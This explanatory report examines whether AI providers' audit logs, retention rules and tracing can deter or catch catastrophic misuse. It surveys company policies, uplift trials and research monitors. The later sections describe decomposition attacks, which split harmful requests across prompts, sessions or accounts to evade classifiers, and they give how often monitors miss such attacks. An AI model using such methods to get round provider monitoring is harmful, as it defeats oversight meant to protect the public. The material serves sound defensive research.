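# Can audit logging and traceability of AI systems deter or limit deliberate catastrophic misuse?

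## What does it mean to log and trace the use of an AI system?

An audit log is a time-stamped record of who used an AI system, what they sent to it, and what the system returned or did. Traceability is the ability to link a use of the system to the account, person or organisation behind it. Companies that sell access to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, keep records partly for purposes such as billing customers and finding software faults, and can also search these records for misuse. Some policy researchers want governments to require such records, in case someone uses a model to prepare an attack that could kill thousands of people or shut down a power grid.

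### One request, from account to answer

A user creates the first record by opening an account, before asking the system anything. The user typically gives the provider an email address and often a phone number or payment card, and the provider's servers can record the internet address of the connection. Software developers connect their programs to the system using a secret key from the provider, which the programs attach to every request. A developer may have thousands of customers behind a single key, and the provider sees them as one customer unless the developer passes on something that distinguishes them.

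The request travels over an encrypted connection, so eavesdroppers can't read it on the way. The provider's server then decrypts it. Most current commercial systems process their inputs as readable text, as de Mello Barreto (2025) points out in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The server can therefore log both the request's metadata (time, account, model, length) and its content. The metadata can show that one account sent four thousand requests overnight, but finding out what they were about requires the content.

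Before the model answers, the provider may run the prompt through a classifier, an automated system that scores prompts, outputs or accounts for signs of misuse. The provider can log this score too. The model then produces its answer. A plain chatbot only writes text, but an agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps, also searches the web, runs programs and sends commands to other computers. No one can reconstruct what happened from a log that leaves out those actions and their results. A second classifier may check the output before it reaches the user. The provider then stores the prompt and output for a time, called the retention period, before deleting them. Some customers have zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after answering.

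People tend to use "logging" to mean several different activities. Suppose an account spends three weeks asking about the control software of one town's water plant. Logging is recording each exchange. Monitoring is searching the record as it grows, so that a classifier or an employee might notice the pattern in the second week. Auditing is checking the record afterwards, perhaps because the pumps have failed and investigators want to know whether anyone used a chatbot to plan it. Tracing is linking the account to a person or institution. A provider can log everything without monitoring any of it, or monitor well but fail to trace a user who paid with a stolen card or bought the account from a reseller. Know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is and whether their use fits their stated purpose, are meant to prevent that failure of tracing.

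Investigators can also trace in the opposite direction, starting from a text and looking for the account that produced it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes two methods. The provider can watermark its outputs by making the model slightly more likely to choose certain words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector can find it in a long enough passage. The provider can also keep a database of everything the model has written and search it for a match. Paraphrasing the text with another AI system can remove a watermark. The database takes a lot of computing, raises privacy problems and sometimes matches the wrong text.

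### Catastrophic misuse and who might attempt it

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Most misuse in this sense is fraud, fake imagery, propaganda and petty hacking. Catastrophic misuse, the most severe kind, is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or cripple essential services, through biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or large-scale cyber attacks. Such cyber attacks have precedents that did not involve AI. De Mello Barreto cites Triton, malware that in 2017 targeted petrochemical plants in the Middle East and tried to disable their safety mechanisms. Governments are now concerned about AI being used in these ways. In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, said the service was tracking the possible use of AI by rogue actors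 to develop chemical and biological weapons and to attack national infrastructure, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

Logging affects four kinds of actor differently. A lone attacker has nobody to ask for help, which makes a chatbot attractive. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, but to be held back by their own lack of laboratory skill. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to put information to use, and can spread its questions over several members' accounts. A state is already highly capable, so it gains less in relative terms, though Chan and colleagues add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms once a state combines it with specialists, proprietary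 data and advanced laboratories. The fourth kind is a state's proxy, a criminal gang, militia or contractor that acts for a government while the government denies involvement. Investigators who trace an account to a proxy still have to identify the government behind it.

Chan and colleagues also single out insiders, people with legitimate access who can bypass verification and monitoring. An insider may belong to any of these groups or to none. Know-your-customer checks are a weak defence against insiders because their credentials are real.

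### Five ways a record could reduce harm

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which an actor acquires the capabilities, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Logs can help at more than one of these stages, most directly before any harm occurs. If a provider's staff see an attack being prepared, they can alert the police or the intended target, and the authorities can interrupt the plot. This is the most valuable use of a log and also the hardest, because someone has to find the plot in an enormous volume of innocent traffic, judge it correctly, identify who is behind the account, and do all this in time.

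To ban a user, the provider needs only enough suspicion to close an account, and it need not know the person's name. If the ban is a false positive (an innocent request or user that the system wrongly marks as dangerous), a biology student loses a subscription, whereas a mistaken tip to the police might do far more harm. However, a banned user can go elsewhere, which De Mello Barreto gives as the main shortcoming of monitoring that each company does alone. Criminologists use the term "displacement" for misuse that moves to another tool, place or method when someone guards the first one.

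A record may also deter people who never appear in it. Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by making the actor expect that others will identify and punish them. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that providers would discourage further attempts if they could trace text back to its source when police present a warrant. This kind of deterrence depends on what the would-be attacker believes, so even an unread log can deter people who think investigators will read it later. However good a log is, it has no such effect if nobody has heard of it. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making the actor expect it to fail. A log contributes to denial only if it visibly helps to interrupt plots and close accounts.

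After an attack, investigators can use the log as evidence for attribution, which means establishing, to a stated level of confidence, who carried out or sponsored the attack. Chat records will seldom be enough on their own, so investigators would consider them alongside malware samples, laboratory forensics, purchase records and intelligence. They can use the log only if they request it before the retention period ends.

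Finally, defenders can learn from records of attacks and failed attempts. A provider that has seen how one group split up its questions can train a classifier on the pattern and warn its competitors. A software company can fix the flaw an attacker was probing.

Interrupting a plot or banning a user therefore requires a person or program to read the log before the attack, while punishment and attribution can happen afterward. Defenders can also learn from the log after an attack if they read it before the next one, but this helps little if the first attack caused a pandemic. For ordinary crime, these later uses can justify logging on their own, because police get many chances to catch a repeat offender. With mass-casualty attacks, there may be only one chance, so the case for logging depends heavily on whether the log is read in time and whether fear of being traced deters anyone.

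### How much AI adds to an attack

How much logging and tracing matter depends partly on uplift, which is how much further a person gets with an AI system than with other available sources. If the uplift is small, attackers lose little by avoiding systems that keep logs.

The best evidence on laboratory work in biology is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work on tasks that model building a virus from its known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without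 it (6.6%).

That is close to no effect on the main measure, but the trial cannot rule out a real one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had little statistical power. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do.

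AI helped novices more with work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chan and colleagues report that, among 57 novices given written, coding and other digital tasks, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The gap between computer and laboratory results is partly due to hands-on skill that nobody learns from text and partly due to bad advice. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND analyzed the laboratory trial's transcripts and found that the models were frequently wrong, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Bad advice should become less of a barrier as models improve, and the models in the trial are now well over a year old, so I would not treat the 5.2% as an upper limit.

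 The 5.2% is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

Participants with AI in the trial averaged 23 prompts a day. Logs can therefore be useful even when the AI gives a would-be attacker little real help, because the attacker may still leave weeks of incriminating questions on the provider's servers.

Recent hacking tests measure what models can do unaided. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, the first model to finish an easier, weakly defended network in AISI's tests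 did so in only 3 of 10 attempts.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's external machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the results are evidence of capability more than of uplift in the strict sense. Reports of real attacks are more modest so far. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. AI gave the attackers speed, persistence and low cost, but they exploited known kinds of weakness and gained no abilities that ordinary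 attackers lacked.

Biological plots and hacking by AI models pose nearly opposite problems for anyone reading logs. A biological plot would leave a record of conversations, probably over weeks or months, but the dangerous work would happen where the provider cannot see it. When a model does the hacking itself, the provider's log can contain the attack, command by command, but there may be little time to act on it. Help Net Security reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A bill that size would hardly stand out on a business account, and an attack launched over a weekend may succeed before a reviewer opens the log on Monday.

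### Why the type of model matters

All of this assumes that users reach the model through a provider. That is true of a closed model, which its developer keeps on its own or rented servers, so the company can record or refuse every request and cut users off. An open-weight model is published by its developer as files that anyone with enough computing power can run, alter and share. Someone who runs it on their own machine sends nothing to the developer. They control any log and can switch it off or delete it, and they can often remove the model's safeguards too.

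The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access. An inference provider can keep the same records as the developer of a closed model, but the provider or its government decides whether it does. A customer who objects to the logging can switch to another provider or rent the hardware directly.

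How much this weakens logging depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this measurement does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps closed models have made since. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, nonetheless expects open models to roughly match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027, Help Net Security reports. If he is right, then for perhaps another year an attacker who wants that level of skill will have to go through a provider that could be keeping a log.

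## What do AI providers record today, and how long do they keep it?

The main providers log most use of their strongest models and delete the text after about 30 days, unless something in it looked dangerous. Large business customers can often get an exemption. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to end that exemption for its most capable models, but it has since reversed much of that change.

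### What the records contain

OpenAI's developer guide describes three kinds of data that the company may store from its API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to a model. Abuse-monitoring logs help OpenAI enforce its rules, and can contain prompts, responses and classifier scores. "Application state" is whatever a feature has to store to work, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file. "System data" covers account details, billing and usage statistics, but not the text of prompts or responses. The internet address of a connection, if the provider keeps it, is also system data.

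Records of what an agent did are more scattered. When Claude runs a program on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic can keep data from that session for up to 30 days, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. When Claude issues commands to the customer's own computer, the screenshots and files stay with the customer, and Anthropic sees only the commands and whatever results the customer's software sends back. OpenAI's models can also call on outside services, whose operators set their own retention periods. Investigators may therefore need records from the provider, the customer and one or two other firms to reconstruct an attack by an agent.

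On 11 November 2026, Google introduced an optional safety identifier for end users, which developers can attach to each request they send to Gemini models, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*. The identifier distinguishes users who share a single developer's key, so reviewers could pick out one suspicious user among a developer's customers if the developer attaches it.

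### What is left after the text has gone

Some of these records outlast the conversation. If a classifier flags a business customer's chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention. When OpenAI's models run on Google's cloud without content logging, Google still records billing data, response times and the amount of text processed, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. OpenAI's own exemptions remove "customer content" from the abuse log but leave account and billing records and, apparently, classifier scores.

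Suppose investigators identify a suspect's account a year after an attack. They could probably learn who paid for it, how heavily the suspect used it, and perhaps that a classifier once gave it a high score for biological risk. They could read the conversations only if a classifier had flagged them at the time or the suspect had left them in the account's saved history. A careful attacker would delete the history, so the conversations deleted on schedule would be those from plots the classifiers missed, which investigators would most want to read.

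Thirty days is also short compared with how long the work takes. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 39 sessions, which would take nearly eight weeks at five a week. By the last session, a 30-day log would be missing more than three weeks of early questions.

### How long each provider keeps the text

Google has several tiers of logging on its cloud platform for AI models, formerly called Vertex AI. For most of its own models, Google stores a prompt only if a classifier flags it as suspicious, and keeps it for up to 90 days. For the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it designates "Advanced AI", Google logs every prompt and response. Its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, as revised on 30 July 2026, limits retention of these logs to 30 days. The limit in May was 60 days, a figure that still appears in some accounts.

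Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells Claude through a service called Bedrock. AWS keeps prompts and outputs from the Fable models, the widely available versions of Anthropic's strongest models, for up to 30 days, according to its *Data retention*. AWS staff may review these prompts and outputs, but AWS does not pass them to Anthropic.

Anthropic's own documents differ slightly on data retention for its less capable models. Its developer documentation says the company keeps no conversation content from the API by default, while its help page says the company deletes it within 30 days. The table's retention periods for the consumer plans come from BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?*, a third-party guide. It is a weaker source, and its figure for the API conflicts with Anthropic's.

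| Service | How long the provider keeps prompts and outputs | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; approved customers can keep their content out of the log |
| Google: most Gemini models | Up to 90 days, for suspicious prompts only | Customers with a Master Agreement, a separate contract from the online terms, are exempt by default |
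| Google: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Up to 30 days, inside the customer's own cloud environment | No human review for customers with a Master Agreement |
| Google: Claude Mythos and Fable; GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | Up to 30 days | Zero retention for some projects, if the model's developer approves |
| Claude consumer plans (BAA Atlas) | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training on their chats | No zero retention |
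| Anthropic API: most models | None by default, or at most 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years, even under zero retention |
| Anthropic API: Mythos and Fable | 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years; temporary zero retention on Fable for eligible customers |
| AWS Bedrock: Claude Fable | Up to 30 days | Zero retention for eligible customers |

OpenAI keeps nearly all API traffic for 30 days, so its staff can go back and look at requests that seemed harmless when they arrived. Google keeps prompts for 90 days, but only those that have already attracted suspicion, and the log for that tier doesn't include the model's answers. OpenAI's log is therefore more useful for finding a plot that nobody has noticed yet, even though it is kept for less time.

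### Zero retention in practice

OpenAI offers two exemptions, both of which need its approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps a customer's prompts and outputs out of the abuse log, but features such as saved responses can still store them. Zero Data Retention does the same and also switches off the storage of responses. Under either exemption, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

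Some data is still kept under either arrangement. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for human review, regardless of the customer's contract. Some features need to store data, and the exemption does not cover data used with them. Anthropic keeps more flagged content, as the table shows, so its version amounts to zero retention only for exchanges that its classifiers do not flag.

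OpenAI has instead reserved the right to withdraw the exemption. Under a provision called Safety Retention, it can make particular models ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag in that customer's use of those models, and have staff read it. OpenAI cannot recover text it never stored, so the record starts only once it is already suspicious. It also promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is sensible when an honest company has one bad user or a stolen key, but gives the customer a warning if the customer is the attacker.

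### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners, while Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards for biology and hacking, went on general sale. For both, and for future models of similar ability, Anthropic required data to be kept for 30 days on every platform. This rule overrode zero-retention agreements that organisations had already signed, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, issued to clients the next day. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

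The reason for storing conversations, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, was that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and each request in a spying or extortion campaign may look harmless on its own. Anthropic promised that its staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log would record each access.

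Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later gave part of the reason for applying such a rule to banks and software companies, even though they are unlikely to be planning mass killings. Some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. If a company has zero retention, its exemption also covers an attacker who steals its key or a malicious employee.

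Customers objected at once. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Microsoft worried that an investigation of flagged content could expose confidential data to a rival. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* describes how other companies followed. The software company Palantir pressed for zero-retention guarantees that Anthropic could not revoke. Nvidia used its own Nemotron models instead of Anthropic's for its proprietary projects. The consultancy Booz Allen barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software.

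Regulated firms had more practical problems. Anthropic reports that a company may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts if it lets a new vendor store its data. Some firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff.

Some security specialists defended the rule. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that companies already keep logs of email and database activity, and compared the complaints to the early outcry over cloud computing. For data too sensitive even for 30-day logs, he recommended running open-weight models locally.

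Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its 30-day retention policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in August in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. OpenAI did not follow, and announced that it was testing a way to look for patterns of misuse while preserving zero retention. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the 30 days of records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. On AWS that exception runs until 31 December 2026 and covers internal use only, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of the AWS announcement.

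An early version of the new system came out on 23 November. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz called it a stark change from the June policy, although Anthropic still requires someone to keep the records for 30 days. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system is now in public beta.

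Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out the retention rules in force in late November 2026 for versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Mythos and Fable. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days by default, and longer when needed for a safety investigation or to meet a legal duty. Eligible customers can have zero retention on the three Fable models for a limited time, for their own internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may pass this option on to their own eligible business customers. Anthropic can withdraw zero retention, including in response to misuse, and its real-time classifiers still check all traffic. *Covered Models* lists no zero-retention option for Mythos.

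For now, some large organisations can use Fable without leaving the 30-day record that Anthropic called necessary in June. Anthropic can still keep exchanges that its classifiers flag as they happen, but an attack spread across harmless-looking requests would leave few records to search. How serious this gap is depends on how many customers are exempt, and Anthropic gives no number in its announcement or on its policy page.

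### What goes unrecorded, and what outsiders can check

The strictest logging applies to the newest models. Anthropic did not extend the 30-day rule to the latest version of Opus, its next most capable line, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. AWS keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, whatever setting the customer chooses. Google leaves prompt logging off by default for the open-weight models it hosts.

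Different companies hold the records that do exist. AWS does not share prompts with Anthropic, so if an attacker splits a project between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, each company can read only part of the text. Google, by contrast, requires customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on its cloud to agree to share the records with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Eligible Anthropic customers can get logs showing who has accessed their data, which protects them against snooping. But the providers' retention policies give regulators and independent researchers no comparable way to check how often staff search the records or how many dangerous accounts staff miss.

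In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty ways to govern AI models in use. One is "authenticated account identity and request tracing", where the provider verifies its customers, keeps logs it can link to them, and gives regulators or auditors access under documented procedures. Ansari rates it "currently deployable", the highest of four grades, and finds commercial versions at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS.

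The grade means only that at least one major provider has the underlying technology in commercial use. Ansari assesses separately whether the mechanism would satisfy a regulator or withstand an attacker. The evidence on identity and logs is good. For instance, AWS ties requests to customer identities, and Anthropic collects identity documents in some circumstances. There is less evidence of access for regulators, because most of the tools Ansari lists let customers inspect their own accounts. The evidence also dates from 22 May 2026, before Anthropic's rule and Google's cut from 60 days to 30.

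Ansari also tested each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles, such as end user or the company that runs the model. Six of these do not apply to request tracing. Ansari judges tracing adequate against two of the others, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, because such a state would also control the log.

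## How can stored records reveal an attack that single requests hide?

A person preparing an attack can ask a chatbot many questions that a student, an engineer or a novelist might also ask. The provider may learn a lot from the whole set that it would miss in any single question, but only if it has kept the earlier requests or some trace of them. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that unusual activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour", according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*.

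### From a suspicious request to a ban

Detection usually starts with a classifier that scores how suspicious each request is as it arrives. The classifier has to be fast and use little compute because it runs on all traffic, nearly all of it harmless, and any delay affects every user. The provider's software can add up the scores for each account, so that ten mildly suspicious requests in a month count for more than one alarming question. It may also look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, device or internet address, or requests that closely resemble each other. When the total for an account or group of accounts crosses a threshold, a more capable model or an employee reads the history. The reviewer can dismiss the case, restrict or ban the account, or refer the case to the authorities.

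OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes part of this process for developers who build products on GPT-5 and its successors. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If those requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. That week gives an honest developer time to find one bad customer, but it would be far too long during an attack. Developers can choose to attach an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI act against a single user. It can then withhold an answer while it runs more checks, or block the user when it is confident of a violation. OpenAI relies on the developer to stop a blocked person from opening another account.

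According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained employees review each flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. If the reviewers ban someone, the ban can extend to that person's other accounts.

A provider can also respond to suspicion without banning anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful applications) from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also has a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations. The company tested it on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals the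 user's intent.

Providers adopted the per-request part of this process first. In mid-2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, surveyed its members' published safety frameworks. All of them mentioned automated checks on inputs and outputs, but only some mentioned monitoring a user's behaviour over time (*Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, 2025). Such monitoring calls for caution, according to the Forum, because it is hard to define an abusive pattern without intruding on privacy or flagging legitimate biologists.

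### Why the pieces look harmless

Most of the work in a harmful project is ordinary. Someone trying to grow a pathogen has to sterilise equipment, keep cells alive and find out why a batch died, and thousands of students do the same every week. Someone breaking into a company's network reads documentation, writes short scripts and tests whether a password works, as system administrators do every day. A classifier strict enough to stop all these requests would make the model useless to the students and administrators. A better classifier helps only up to a point, because the request often doesn't contain the information needed to tell a plotter from a student.

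Researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness a decomposition attack. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much it helps. They assembled 50 biology questions that well-guarded models refused and weaker models got wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time, because it refused nearly everything. Accuracy rose to 50.6% when a weak, unguarded model broke each question into smaller ones, put those to GPT-5 and worked out an answer from the replies. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the right answers were lucky guesses, but guessing can't account for most of the increase.

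A harmful project is even harder to recognise when its pieces are spread over separate conversations. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a simple incendiary device, with the same sub-tasks delivered in three ways. An attack succeeded if the model supplied at least half of what the project needed. This happened in 18.7% of runs when all the sub-tasks came in one prompt, 26% when they came over one conversation and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. But splitting made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

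The same thing happens with hacking. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested an open-weight model on a set of difficult security exercises. The model solved none of them alone, but it solved between 37% and 40% when it directed agents running on a stronger closed model, each given only its own small task. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly all attacks within a single conversation but about a fifth of those spread across several.

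### Tests of monitoring across requests

The simplest remedy is to judge the user's history instead of the latest request. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues kept the 30 most suspicious of up to 400 prompts from each simulated user and had a language model read them together. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Judging users by these stored prompts raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one, which the researchers had trained on examples of the attack.

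Detection also depends on which requests the provider keeps. In the same study, a window holding only a user's most recent requests, fewer than 100, worked well when about half of the requests were harmful. When harmless requests greatly outnumbered harmful ones, the early evidence dropped out of the window before the later evidence arrived. Keeping the most suspicious prompts avoids that problem, but a large volume of harmless requests still increased false positives for every detector in the study.

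Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, stores a checklist for each user instead of their prompts. Experts list in advance the components that a given attack requires. After each session, a language model reads what the assistant produced and checks off any components the user has obtained. The system flags the user once enough components for one attack are checked off. Checks are permanent, so repeated or irrelevant sessions do not dilute them. Magnet uses only what users received, not what they say they are doing, because they can easily lie about that.

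In Isak and Dressman's test on 336 histories, Magnet caught 75.0% of the harmful ones, while checking each session separately caught 44.6%. The published scores imply that Magnet also raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging about six of 168 harmless histories (3.6%), compared with about three for the session-by-session check. Magnet recognises only attacks that an expert has already broken down, and the test assumed that each attacker kept to one account.

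To catch an attack spread across several accounts, a monitor has to group requests by something other than the user's name. The 2026 system by Brown and colleagues groups them by content. A monitor that uses little compute scores each request, and the system places it in a cluster with similar requests from any account. If suspicion builds up in a cluster, a second language model reviews the worst examples together to check whether they belong to one campaign. This review is rare enough that about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

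In a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering system caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false positive rate caught 55%. The clustering system caught attacks about 30% earlier than the standard monitor. With only ten harmless conversations per harmful one, it caught between 81% and 87%. This trend is discouraging because the real ratio must be far higher than 100 to one. Six testers with full knowledge of the system then attacked it for two months, and the researchers used the results to strengthen it. The researchers still conclude that someone who works very hard at disguise can hide evidence from the system.

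In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider knows nothing about who is asking. They trained a small model to place fragments of the same harmful aim close together, even when the fragments are about different subjects, and the system blocks a request that lands too near an earlier one. On a collection of 3.62 million requests, split between training and testing, it interrupted more than 76% of previously unseen harmful aims and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test it intervened, on average, between the second and third fragment. But *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, argues that monitoring across requests works when a provider can group one user's requests and fails when it cannot link the identities behind them.

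A monitor also has to raise the alarm in time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) ran 17 versions of a monitor on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. The better versions distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95 on split-up tasks. The researchers then counted an alarm as a success only if it came after the agent's first harmful step and before the agent achieved the attacker's goal. For a typical split-up task, that interval was ten messages long, and every version did poorly at raising the alarm within it.

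All of these systems are research prototypes. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) noted in July 2025 that nobody had published an evaluation of the monitors that companies such as Anthropic run in-house. These in-house monitors could be considerably better than the prototypes, since the companies have far more data on actual misuse.

### The argument that one catch is enough

A monitor that misses most dangerous requests may still catch most of the people who make them. A small group of non-experts trying to build a biological weapon would keep getting stuck and need many hours of advice, which means hundreds of requests, perhaps thousands. The provider has to recognise only one of these requests, then ban the user and alert investigators before the project is finished.

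Some illustrative numbers show how strong the effect is. Suppose that each request from a plotter has a 1% chance of being flagged, and that the plotter sends 300. The chance that every request gets through is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The chance of at least one flag is therefore

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

A classifier that misses 99 dangerous requests out of 100 would thus flag 19 plotters out of 20.

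The assumption of hundreds of requests is reasonable for today's novices. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI sent roughly 900 prompts each, and most still failed. But the assumption may not hold for better models. If a plotter could get the same help in 30 requests, the chance of a flag in this example would drop from 95% to 26%. A handful of answers from a model that knew more than human experts might be enough to do serious damage, and then the argument would fail altogether. With agents, however, one instruction can set off thousands of commands, so a provider that scores the agent's actions as well as the user's prompts gets many more chances to flag an attack.

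The argument also applies to some crimes better than others. A provider can miss many everyday cybercrimes and still keep the total harm down, because each fraud does limited damage. It cannot tolerate such misses when the crime is an attack on a power grid or a plot to release a pathogen.

Sending more requests also raises an innocent user's chance of being flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless requests, someone who sends 300 of them has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9999^300) of at least one false flag. Heavy users are the most likely to be falsely flagged, and in biology they are mostly professionals and students.

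Late flags weaken the result further. With a 1% chance of a flag per request, half of all plotters would be flagged by their 69th request and 78% by their 150th. About 17% would get their first flag in the second half of the project, when they already have most of the help they wanted.

Real classifier errors tend to cluster, but the arithmetic assumes that each request has an independent chance of being flagged. Suppose half of all plotters work on something the classifier has never learned to recognise. They can send 300 requests or 3,000 without being flagged, and the overall detection rate falls to about 48%. Or suppose the 300 requests fall into 30 batches, and the classifier gives every request in a batch the same result. There are then only 30 independent chances to catch the plotter, and the detection rate is 26% again.

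When false flags cluster on the same innocent users, fewer people are flagged, but each is flagged more often. If 100 users made 300 requests each, they would get about three false flags in total. If each flagged user got ten false flags, only 0.3% of users would be affected instead of 3%, but a virologist among them might be flagged every few weeks for doing their job.

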